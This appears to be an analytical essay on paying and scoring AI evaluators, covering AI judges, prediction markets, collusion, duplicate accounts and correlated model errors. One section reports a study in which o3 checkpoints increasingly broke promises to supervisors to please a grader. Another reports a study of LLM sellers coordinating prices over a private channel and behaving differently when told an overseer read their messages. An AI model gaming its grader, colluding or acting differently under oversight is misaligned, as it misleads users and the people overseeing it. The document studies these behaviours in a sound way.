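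A more capable judge was not always safer. On the interval task, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the problem itself in all three attempts and let through only 4 faulty programs, while Opus solved it in one attempt out of three. Gozel therefore recommends testing a judge on the task before relying on it. The experiment covered only four tasks, two of which were too easy for any gap to appear. But the weakness is common in practice, since none of the 24 relevant default settings in eight popular evaluation tools made the judge solve the problem before grading.

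This defence also requires a right answer that the judge can match against the submission. Gozel excluded three other settings from the count because they covered subjective tasks, where committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning. Judging an essay is also subjective, so organisers lack the best-tested protection where they have the least other evidence.

### Settling markets with an AI judge

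In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall proposes using AI judges to settle bets. The creator of a contract would choose a particular language model and its exact instructions, and record both on a blockchain before trading starts. Hall is a political economist at Stanford who advises blockchain projects and works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets.

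The existing ways of settling prediction-market bets often fail. In one market, traders bet on when the 2025 US government shutdown would end, under rules that relied on a government website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website changed only on the 13th, so traders who had correctly said the 12th lost. In another case, someone allegedly edited an online map that determined who won a bet on territory in Ukraine. Hall argues that a fixed AI model has no stake in the outcome and can't be bribed, unlike the token holders who vote on Polymarket's disputes. Traders can also inspect how it is set up before they bet.

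Hall accepts that the model acting as judge will make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for them: "The model doesn’t have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." That may be enough for a fair bet, but not for anyone who reads the price as the probability of the event itself, because traders who allow for the judge's mistakes are forecasting its verdict. Hall also acknowledges that people could plant false reports in the judge's sources, and recommends using several independent sources. A public judge makes this manipulation easier to prepare, since anyone can run the same model and see what evidence would change its verdict.

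Markets face a further difficulty when no new evidence will arrive. If a market resolves to a public model's verdict on whether an essay is good, the easiest way to predict that verdict is to run the model on the essay. The winning evaluators would be copies of that model, and the organiser could get the same answers by running it directly. A market adds something only if the resolution depends on information the evaluators can't easily reproduce, such as the verdict of a careful human jury or the outcome of a future event.

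### Winning over readers who usually disagree

The social network X rewards its AI evaluators for winning human approval. Its Community Notes programme adds explanations to misleading posts, and in July 2025 X began letting developers submit AI systems that write these notes. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and a writer whose notes they rate highly can submit more.

X's published algorithm estimates how much of each rating comes from the rater's general leniency and how much from a match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It shows a note if enough approval remains after accounting for both. A simple majority vote would instead let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked. In a simplified version with two camps, a note's adjusted score is the average of the two camps' approval rates. Suppose 90 raters come from one camp and 10 from the other. If 81 of the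 first group and 1 of the second find a note helpful, it has 82 per cent approval overall but an adjusted score of only 50 per cent. If 63 of the first group and 7 of the second find another note helpful, it has 70 per cent on both measures, so it ranks higher.

Requiring approval from both camps makes it harder for one camp to force a note through, and accuracy is one way to win that approval. But both camps can still approve a false note they believe, and either can block a true one. An AI writer can also raise its approval rate by choosing uncontroversial posts or writing more persuasively. Approval measures accuracy well only if the raters check the evidence.

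### What evaluators learn from verdicts

Developers who want to win such contests have a reason to train their models on past verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns to give more of the kinds that a grader scores highly. The model may learn to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards good work, both kinds of model behave the same way, so scores can't be used to distinguish them.

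Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped what the grader and the leaders favored. They then gave the models a programming task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

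| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though its strength varied by test. The models increasingly sided with the grader when they believed users or developers wanted something else. Højmark and colleagues also tested an OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

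OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training may reduce the tendency. But some users see something similar in a current product. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended.

In a market of evaluators, a model that has learned to give the answers the jury favours would do as well as one that judges the questions on their merits, and perhaps better if the jury is biased. Its judgments would become unreliable if the organiser changed the jury or used the model on questions that nobody was going to check. Hiding which questions the jury will check helps with the second problem, because the model cannot distinguish them from the rest, but it doesn't remove the jury's biases.

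### Learning to match expert judgement

Models are not yet good at predicting some kinds of expert verdict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals a researcher had preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. Almost all the others were close to chance. Other researchers' scores matched the same preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

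With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The test therefore provides little evidence about which model is best, but it does reveal some weaknesses. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points.

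At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss the proposals in pairs and revise their scores, then kept only judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, which raised agreement to 68 per cent. Keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores raised it to the final 77 per cent. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either side had the resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score each batch of 15 proposals, about six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion.

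When experts disagree this often, paying evaluators for matching an expert's verdict gives very noisy rewards. Suppose each pair has a right answer and experts err independently. By the same arithmetic as for the two essay evaluators, experts who agree 53 per cent of the time are each right about 62 per cent of the time. An evaluator that was always right would then match an expert's verdict on only 62 per cent of questions, compared with 50 per cent for one that guessed. If experts agreed 77 per cent of the time, it would match 87 per cent. Discussion and filtering therefore make the payments much more informative, but also limit them to cases that experts find clear.

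Experts may also agree on a plan that fails. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes that judgements of research ideas often reverse once someone has carried out the ideas. It labels choices made during long tasks by their results, and trains a model to make better choices. The model's advice raised another AI agent's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent. A model that matches experts poorly may still be good at predicting what works. If an organiser can carry out even a few of the plans, the results are a better basis for payment than opinions about the proposals.

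## Collusion, duplicate accounts and copying

Under a proper scoring rule, an evaluator that acts alone gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. But evaluators in an open market may agree on their answers, enter under several names or copy one another, and the organiser often cannot tell who controls which model. The fifth condition, that participants act separately, is therefore hard to enforce.

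### Agreeing on a report

Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 0.6 chance of happening, another believes it has a 0.8 chance, and the organiser pays each of them $1 minus their Brier score. The table shows their combined earnings.

| | Both honest | Both report 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens | $0.84 + $0.96 = $1.80 | $0.91 + $0.91 = $1.82 |
| Event does not happen | $0.64 + $0.36 = $1.00 | $0.51 + $0.51 = $1.02 |

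If the two evaluators agree to report 0.7, together they earn two cents more than they would by reporting honestly, whatever happens. This is a form of arbitrage. They can then divide the money so that each ends up one cent better off than under honest reporting.

*Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event gives this opportunity to any group whose members disagree. Under the Brier score, the group's gain is the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average. Two forecasters with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 are three times as far apart as the pair in the table, so they gain nine times as much, or 18 cents. The log score has the same weakness, though under it the pair in the table would agree to report about 0.71.

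The organiser loses more in information than in money. It sees two forecasters who seem to agree on 0.7, so it has no reason to seek other opinions. It can't give more weight to the forecaster it trusts more, or learn from the result which of them was closer. It also can't infer their beliefs from the report, because any shared report between about 0.684 and 0.707 guarantees them a profit. The main exception is an organiser that uses the Brier score and only wants the average forecast, since the group has reason to report that average.

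Forecasters can collude without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects people's forecasts, submits the average under every person's name, and pays each person what their own forecast would have earned. If 100 users' beliefs have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the portal keeps $1 per question without knowing anything about the subject. A company that submits answers on behalf of many AI models could do the same.

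Organisers sometimes pay each evaluator its own score minus all participants' average score, so that the payments add up to zero. The colluders' gain then comes from the other participants. If the two forecasters hold half of the money staked, they gain one cent in total, and if everyone colludes, there is nobody left to take money from. Hanson's market scoring rule is harder to exploit this way. Chun and Shachter's proof for that rule assumes that an outsider trades before each member of the group and that outsiders ignore the members' trades, but real traders respond to the price.

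### A repair and its limits

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment rule could prevent arbitrage by colluding forecasters. Preventing it is easy with two forecasters, because the organiser can pay each one their own score minus the other's, so their total is always zero. Larger groups are harder, since any subset might collude to profit from the rest. In *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) found a rule that works if forecasters can't report probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but it can require enormous payments.

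A general solution came a year later from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*. Apart from a small term that deals with reports of exactly 0 or 1, and after rescaling, each of m forecasters receives

(m − 1)² × (Brier score of the others' average forecast) − (own Brier score)

No forecaster can change the others' average, so each one acting alone still does best by being honest. The multiplier makes a group's total payment depend only on the average of its members' reports. Suppose a third forecaster joins the pair in the table and reports 0.5. Honest reports earn the pair a total of $1.10 if the event happens and $1.90 if it doesn't. The pair would earn the same amounts if both reported 0.7. Changing their average report would raise their total under one outcome and lower it under the other.

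This removes the guaranteed profit, but a group may still expect to gain by lying. Suppose ten forecasters are all certain that an event will happen. If they say so and are right, the average of the others' forecasts is perfect and each forecaster earns nothing. If they all say that it won't happen, each expects to earn 9² − 1, or $80. The lie is not arbitrage, because they would have earned more by reporting their real belief if the event didn't happen, but they are certain that it will.

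Less confident groups have the same temptation. If ten forecasters all think an event has a 50% chance, they earn $20 each by reporting 50% and an average of $40 each by all reporting 100%. Neyman and Roughgarden call this expected arbitrage and ask whether any strictly proper rule can prevent it. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), left the question open. Later that year, Edwards announced two solutions in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) but withdrew the paper after about two months.

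The rule is also impractical for a large open market. With 100 forecasters the multiplier is 9,801, so nearly all of an evaluator's payment depends on how wrong the others are. One person with two accounts can exploit this alone. Suppose that person believes the probability is 0.7 and the only other entrant reports 0.5. Reporting 0.7 from both accounts earns an average of $1.34, while reporting 0 from both earns $1.90.

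### Duplicate accounts

A payment rule resists duplicate accounts if nobody can expect to earn more by splitting a stake among several identities than by placing it all under one. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, uses this definition for wagering mechanisms, in which each participant submits a forecast and stakes money on it, and the organiser redistributes the money once the result is known.

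Paying in proportion to stakes achieves this. In the mechanism that Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, describe, a participant's profit or loss is

stake × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by stake)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Suppose Ana stakes $20 on a forecast of 0.8, Ben stakes $30 on a forecast of 0.5, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.75, the weighted average is 0.834, and Ana wins 20 × 0.126, or $2.52, from Ben. If she had used four accounts with $5 in each, the average would have been the same and each account would have won 63 cents, which again makes $2.52. Giving the accounts different forecasts would only hurt her. By the arithmetic of the first table, she would always do better by putting the average of those forecasts in every account.

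Without stakes, an evaluator can earn more by opening extra accounts. Suppose the organiser pays each account its own score minus the average of the other accounts' scores, in dollars, and an evaluator that scores 0.96 faces three rivals that score 0.75. It earns 21 cents with one account and 52.5 cents with ten. Lambert and colleagues write that such rules "encourage pseudonyms". They also point out that if participants can never lose money, even misinformed people have a reason to enter, and to do so repeatedly.

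Prizes are even more vulnerable to duplicate accounts. Witkowski and colleagues designed a lottery in which honest forecasts give entrants their best chance of winning. If ten equally accurate people enter, each has a 10 per cent chance of the prize, but an entrant who opens nine more accounts holds ten of the nineteen and has a 53 per cent chance. When the prize goes to the highest score, an entrant can also use duplicate accounts to make different bets. If many answers depend on which of two candidates wins an election, for example, someone with two accounts can assume a different winner in each, so that one account will be right.

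Stakes solve this problem only if the payment is proportional to the stake. In Lambert and colleagues' mechanism, someone who expects to beat the average should stake as much as possible and everyone else should stake nothing, so stakes are a weak indication of how confident people are. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) changes this by charging each participant a constant c times the square of their stake. A participant's best stake is then their expected advantage over the others divided by 2c, which makes stakes useful as weights for combining language models' predictions. In the paper's tests on question-answering and forecasting, the combined predictions were about as accurate as those from methods that need central access to every model.

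But the charge makes it profitable to split a stake across accounts. With c at 0.05, the charge is $5 on one $10 stake but only 50 cents in total on ten $1 stakes. Suppose an evaluator expects to score 0.1 above everyone else, and the others have staked $100 in total. With one account, its best stake is $1, on which it expects to earn 5 cents. With ten accounts that each stake $1, it expects to earn about 42 cents. An organiser who uses this rule therefore needs some other way to establish who owns each account.

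The best-known case in machine learning comes from the ImageNet challenge, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit results at least 200 times in under six months, although the rules allowed two submissions a week. The organisers barred the team for a year, and Baidu apologised.

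Nobody established how much the extra submissions had helped. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, against 4.82 for Google. With 100,000 test images, the best of 200 equally good, independent models would, by luck, score an error rate about 0.18 percentage points below its true rate. That is most of Baidu's lead, but versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra submissions probably helped less than that. Questions about dummy accounts also arose in Ethereum's Deep Funding contest, which a later section examines.

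### Copying on Bittensor

Evaluators can copy each other without an agreement or extra accounts. Bittensor is a blockchain network that hosts many separate contests between AI systems. In each contest, participants called miners do a task, such as answering questions, and validators test and score them. The network combines the validators' scores using a method close to a stake-weighted median. It uses the result to pay the miners, and pays validators more if their scores stay close to it.

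For a long time, validators' scores were public as soon as they submitted them. A validator could read the others' scores, submit the combined result and collect a reward without testing any miners. Suppose three validators with equal stakes give a miner 50, 60 and 70. The combined score is 60, so a copier that submits 60 matches it exactly, while two of the three honest validators are ten points away. The copier can therefore earn more per dollar staked than validators who did the work, and it has lower costs.

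Copied scores also make the combined result slower to change. If copiers hold more than half of the stake and repeat the last round's result, the weighted median stays the same, however much the honest validators' scores change. Copying is then the safest way to earn rewards, and it stops the scores from reflecting the miners' performance.

Bittensor responded by delaying disclosure. Validators submit sealed scores, which the network reveals only after a set number of rounds, so copiers have only old scores to work from. If a miner that used to deserve 60 now deserves 80, the copied score is 20 points too low. The Opentensor Foundation, which developed the network, acknowledges that this works only if the miners' relative performance changes during the delay. Where the ranking is stable, old scores are still good enough to copy. A longer delay gives the ranking more time to change, but it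 also keeps miners and users waiting for information. Validators can also still buy each other's scores privately, however long the delay.

Validators on Bittensor are vulnerable to copying because their pay depends on matching one another. Evaluators scored against actual outcomes can also profit by copying under some payment rules. If the organiser pays each evaluator separately by Brier score, a copied forecast earns as much as the original, but under the market scoring rule it earns nothing.

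Chen and colleagues show that whenever participants in Lambert and colleagues' wagering mechanism disagree, someone who knows their forecasts can make a guaranteed profit. If two people stake $1 each on 0.6 and 0.8, a newcomer who stakes $1 on 0.7 gains two thirds of a cent whatever happens. The remedy is to compare each participant's score with the score of the others' average forecast, instead of with the average of their scores. Repeating the average forecast then earns nothing. Luo and colleagues offer their mechanism with and without this protection. The drawback of the protected version is that an evaluator may sometimes earn more when a rival's forecast improves.

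Buterin's rule of paying for the best blend also needs a rule for copies, because the jury's answers can't determine how to divide the credit between identical submissions. If the organiser divides it equally, someone who enters nine copies of a rival's submission takes 90 per cent of what the rival would have earned. Giving all the credit to the earliest submission deals with exact copies but not with slightly altered ones. Sealing every entry until the deadline is simpler, and works if nobody leaks an entry and the organiser uses each set of questions only once.

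### Collusion without an agreement

Trading algorithms can learn to hold back from competing without being told to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) simulated a market in which several algorithms were given an asset's value, other traders bought and sold at random, and the price responded to the total of all orders. The algorithms used a simple form of reinforcement learning that records how much each action has earned in each situation. Although they could not communicate, they learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders should, which raised their profits and made prices less informative.

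A simpler market shows why traders can earn more if they all buy less. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and every share they buy raises the price by 10 cents. If they compete, each does best by buying about 33 shares. The price rises by $6.67 and each earns $111. If each buys only 25, the price rises by $5 and each earns $125. The price then reflects half of what they know, instead of the two thirds it would reflect if they competed.

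Either trader could earn even more by trading aggressively while the other holds back. If one buys 37.5 shares and the other buys 25, the first earns $141. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two reasons why the algorithms hold back anyway. When there is little random trading, an unusual price reveals that someone has traded aggressively, and the algorithms learn to respond with a period of aggressive trading that makes the original trade unprofitable overall. When there is a lot of random trading, an algorithm that happens to lose money on an aggressive trade stops trying such trades and never discovers that they are profitable on average. If all the algorithms learn in the same way, they all become too cautious.

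This result carries over to an ordinary prediction market, where evaluators with the same information profit by leaving the price partly wrong. If an organiser scores each forecast separately, a rival's caution doesn't raise an evaluator's payment, so the result doesn't apply. Open entry should also help correct the price, since a newcomer who knows the asset's value could earn $62.50 in the example from the gap that the two cautious traders left. But newcomers who use the same learning method may acquire the same caution.

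Language models can discuss prices openly. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five AI sellers and five AI buyers trade lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In the main setting, every seller used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and could send the other sellers one message per round. In some sessions, the sellers' instructions included a warning that an overseer was reading their messages, or a message from the chief executive demanding healthy profit margins. The table gives the averages, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the price.

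| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure for profit | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and an AI judge found more signs of coordination in their reasoning. But the difference in trade prices is uncertain because the uncertainty intervals overlap, and these sellers earned less because they made fewer sales. An overseer clearly reduced prices when there was no pressure for profit, but had almost no effect when there was.

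The pressure on sellers is weak evidence of collusion. The chief executive told them that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission them if margins were unhealthy. A seller following those instructions would hold out for a high price even without contact with the others. Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90, the midpoint between the two valuations, as higher than competition would produce. But with five buyers and five sellers trading one lot each, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand.

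For evaluators, the experiment mainly shows that models with a shared interest and a private channel may use the channel to coordinate. Auction sellers have that shared interest, because each gains when the others keep their prices up. Evaluators gain much less from coordinating if each is paid for how well its own forecasts match outcomes. They can collect the small arbitrage profit described above, but each loses money if they agree on a false forecast. Collusion is a greater danger where evaluators are paid for agreeing with one another or can influence the resolver. Models may also give similar answers without coordinating, as the next section discusses.

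### Evaluators and the people they judge

Evaluators can also collude with the people whose work they judge. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited by private firms that they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, got randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate reports.

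Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements found that 59 per cent did. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard, and the plants responded by polluting less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeated measurements or the bonus for accuracy.

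AI companies sometimes pay the organisations that test their models, which creates a similar conflict. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that could be used to study this conflict. It has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and 51 groups of customers. Language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders in some runs, and fixed rules made their decisions in others. In the main experiment, keeping test questions private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and moved them further apart on the other three.

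Dave and colleagues examine conflicts of interest only in a small additional comparison, which explores whether an evaluator that charges for submissions, lets developers publish their best attempt and sells early access would favour rich developers over those that serve customers best. They report that in one small comparison even the direction of the effect on market concentration depended on whether language models or fixed rules controlled the participants. They also write that the simulation "predicts no real market". It can suggest how capture might spread through a market, but it can't estimate how common capture is, and because it has only one evaluator, it can't show whether competition for clients would make evaluators more lenient.

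A market that pays evaluators according to outcomes has some of the features that worked in Gujarat, since the organiser pays the evaluators, checks their answers and rewards accuracy. But a proper scoring rule offers little protection against small bribes. Suppose the organiser pays $100 times 1 minus the Brier score, and an evaluator believes that a company's product has a 0.7 chance of passing a safety test. Reporting 0.8 costs the evaluator $1 on average, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion. If the published forecast is the average of twenty such evaluators' reports, the company can raise it by ten percentage points by bribing all of them, for little more than $20 in total. If the organiser's payments were 100 times larger, the bribes would cost about $2,000, which may still be cheap for a company about to launch a product.

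## When many evaluators amount to only a few

Evaluators that never copy or collude can still make the same mistakes, so the sixth condition is that their errors differ. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the answers. If one model's forecasts are always ten percentage points above another's, the two never agree, but their errors have a correlation of 1. Different names, owners, prompts and writing styles are at best indirect evidence that errors differ.

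### What averaging gains

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much a group gains by averaging its answers:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between the members' answers and the group's average answer. Suppose three evaluators give an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The group's average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, and the difference of 0.027 is the spread. The spread depends only on the forecasts, so an organiser can calculate it before the result is known.

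The spread is never negative, so the average answer is at least as good as the average member. It may still be worse than the best member, as it is here. More spread helps only if it rises by more than the members' average error. If one of ten evaluators adds random noise with a variance of 0.01 to its forecasts, the spread rises by 0.0009 but the members' average error rises by 0.001, so the group does slightly worse. An organiser who paid a bonus for disagreement would reward the evaluator for adding this noise.

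In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) make the same point about designers who try to maximise diversity. They also note that people often misapply Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, which holds only for squared error with plain or weighted averages. They derive similar identities for other scores, including one for the log score that applies when forecasts are combined by a normalised geometric mean. Majority votes have no such identity, and disagreement can make them better or worse.

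### The effective number

Suppose n evaluators are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of ρ. The effective number of evaluators, meaning how many independent ones would average out error equally well, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This follows from the variance of an average. If each evaluator's error has variance s², the average of n independent errors has variance s²/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average rises to s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

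With a correlation of 0.6, 10 evaluators count as about 1.56 independent ones, and 100 count as about 1.66. However many there are, they can't count as more than 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or about 1.67 in this case. Even at a correlation of 0.2, 100 evaluators count as fewer than five. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

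The effective number of evaluators can still make their average look more reliable than it is. Correlation measures whether errors vary together from question to question, so it doesn't detect a constant bias. If every evaluator scores five points too high, plus some independent noise, the correlation between their errors is zero, but averaging their scores still leaves the five-point bias.

The effective number is also a poor guide to how often a majority vote is right. Suppose three evaluators are each right half the time, and any two of them err independently of each other. If all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. If all three are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time. Both cases have the same accuracies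 and pairwise correlations, and an effective number of three.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in practice. All 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 per cent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but no vote among these models could have solved any of them.

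### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models in the group of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the group of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would agree more often than random choice predicts.

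More accurate models made more similar errors. In the group of 71, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about two percentage points. One model from Google and one from a different company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

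Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because they are right, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would show. This excess agreement rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

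Similarity also affects the scoring when the resolver is an AI judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. A market settled by such a judge would shift money toward evaluators that make the same mistakes as the judge.

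The newest studies are about panels of AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
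| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The five small models and six leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies had the most correlated errors. Adding weaker models greatly raised the effective number, but the larger panel was less accurate than those three alone. On 300 other pairs, about the safety of responses, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the three. The effective number measures how fast errors average out, so an organiser also has to consider how large the errors are to begin with.

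Part of the correlation among strong models could come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 per cent of questions and each judge independently errs on 4 per cent. Good judges are then marked wrong together where the key is wrong, and their measured errors have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10 per cent of the key at random barely affected the correlation among their open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the result is weak evidence about judges that are right 92 per cent of the time.

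Forecasting studies have a similar problem. Spiro (2026, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions that had already resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.18 independent ones. However, Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an outcome that nobody could foresee adds the same amount to every model's error and raises the correlation. If two forecasters estimate the chance of heads on a fair coin, each with independent noise of ten percentage points, their errors have a correlation of 0.96. All three models did overestimate how often the answer would be "yes", by a mean of 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove this shared bias.

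Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If each wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, both do so on a share

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 20 per cent, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce shared acceptances from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured that drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same family, using classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. But shared acceptances fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. If the more independent partner is also less accurate, its additional errors can cancel the benefit of the lower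 correlation.

Changing the prompt helps even less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that rewording the instructions barely changed a panel's effective number of votes, and that asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

### Closer scores, different strengths

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, seem at first to contradict these studies. They analysed LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53 per cent, and its lead over the fiftieth by 66 per cent. But developers kept some of their relative strengths. Of 104 combinations of a developer and a category, such as Cohere and creative writing, 29 stayed above or below expectation in every quarter. Overall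 specialisation rose, then declined.

Models with different strengths can still make many of the same mistakes, and category scores don't reveal this because they don't show which questions each model got wrong. Suppose model A misses 10 of 100 mathematics questions and 20 of 100 writing questions, while model B misses 20 and 10. If B misses every mathematics question that A misses, and A misses every writing question that B misses, they share 20 of their 30 errors. The correlation between their errors is then 0.61, and the two models count as 1.24 evaluators. A user who picks the better model for each category gets 20 questions wrong instead of 30, but both models miss those 20, so no way of choosing between their answers can get them right.

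Raman and colleagues also report that the "effective number" of developers whose models people use rose 2.7-fold on one platform offering many models. This is a different quantity. It measures how evenly usage is spread across developers, so it would rise even if all their models made identical mistakes.

### Hong and Page's theorem

The best-known argument that diversity can matter more than ability comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their model, solvers look for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver improves on a starting point by its own method until it gets stuck. Another member of the group then continues from there, and the group stops when nobody can improve the solution further.

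They assume that no solver always finds the best solution, that any solution short of the best can be improved by some kind of solver, and that one kind is better on average than all the others. They then prove that a large enough random group will almost certainly beat a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a much larger pool. In a pool that large, the best individuals are all of the same kind, so they all get stuck on the same solutions. The random group very probably includes every kind, in which case some member can always improve a solution that falls short of the best.

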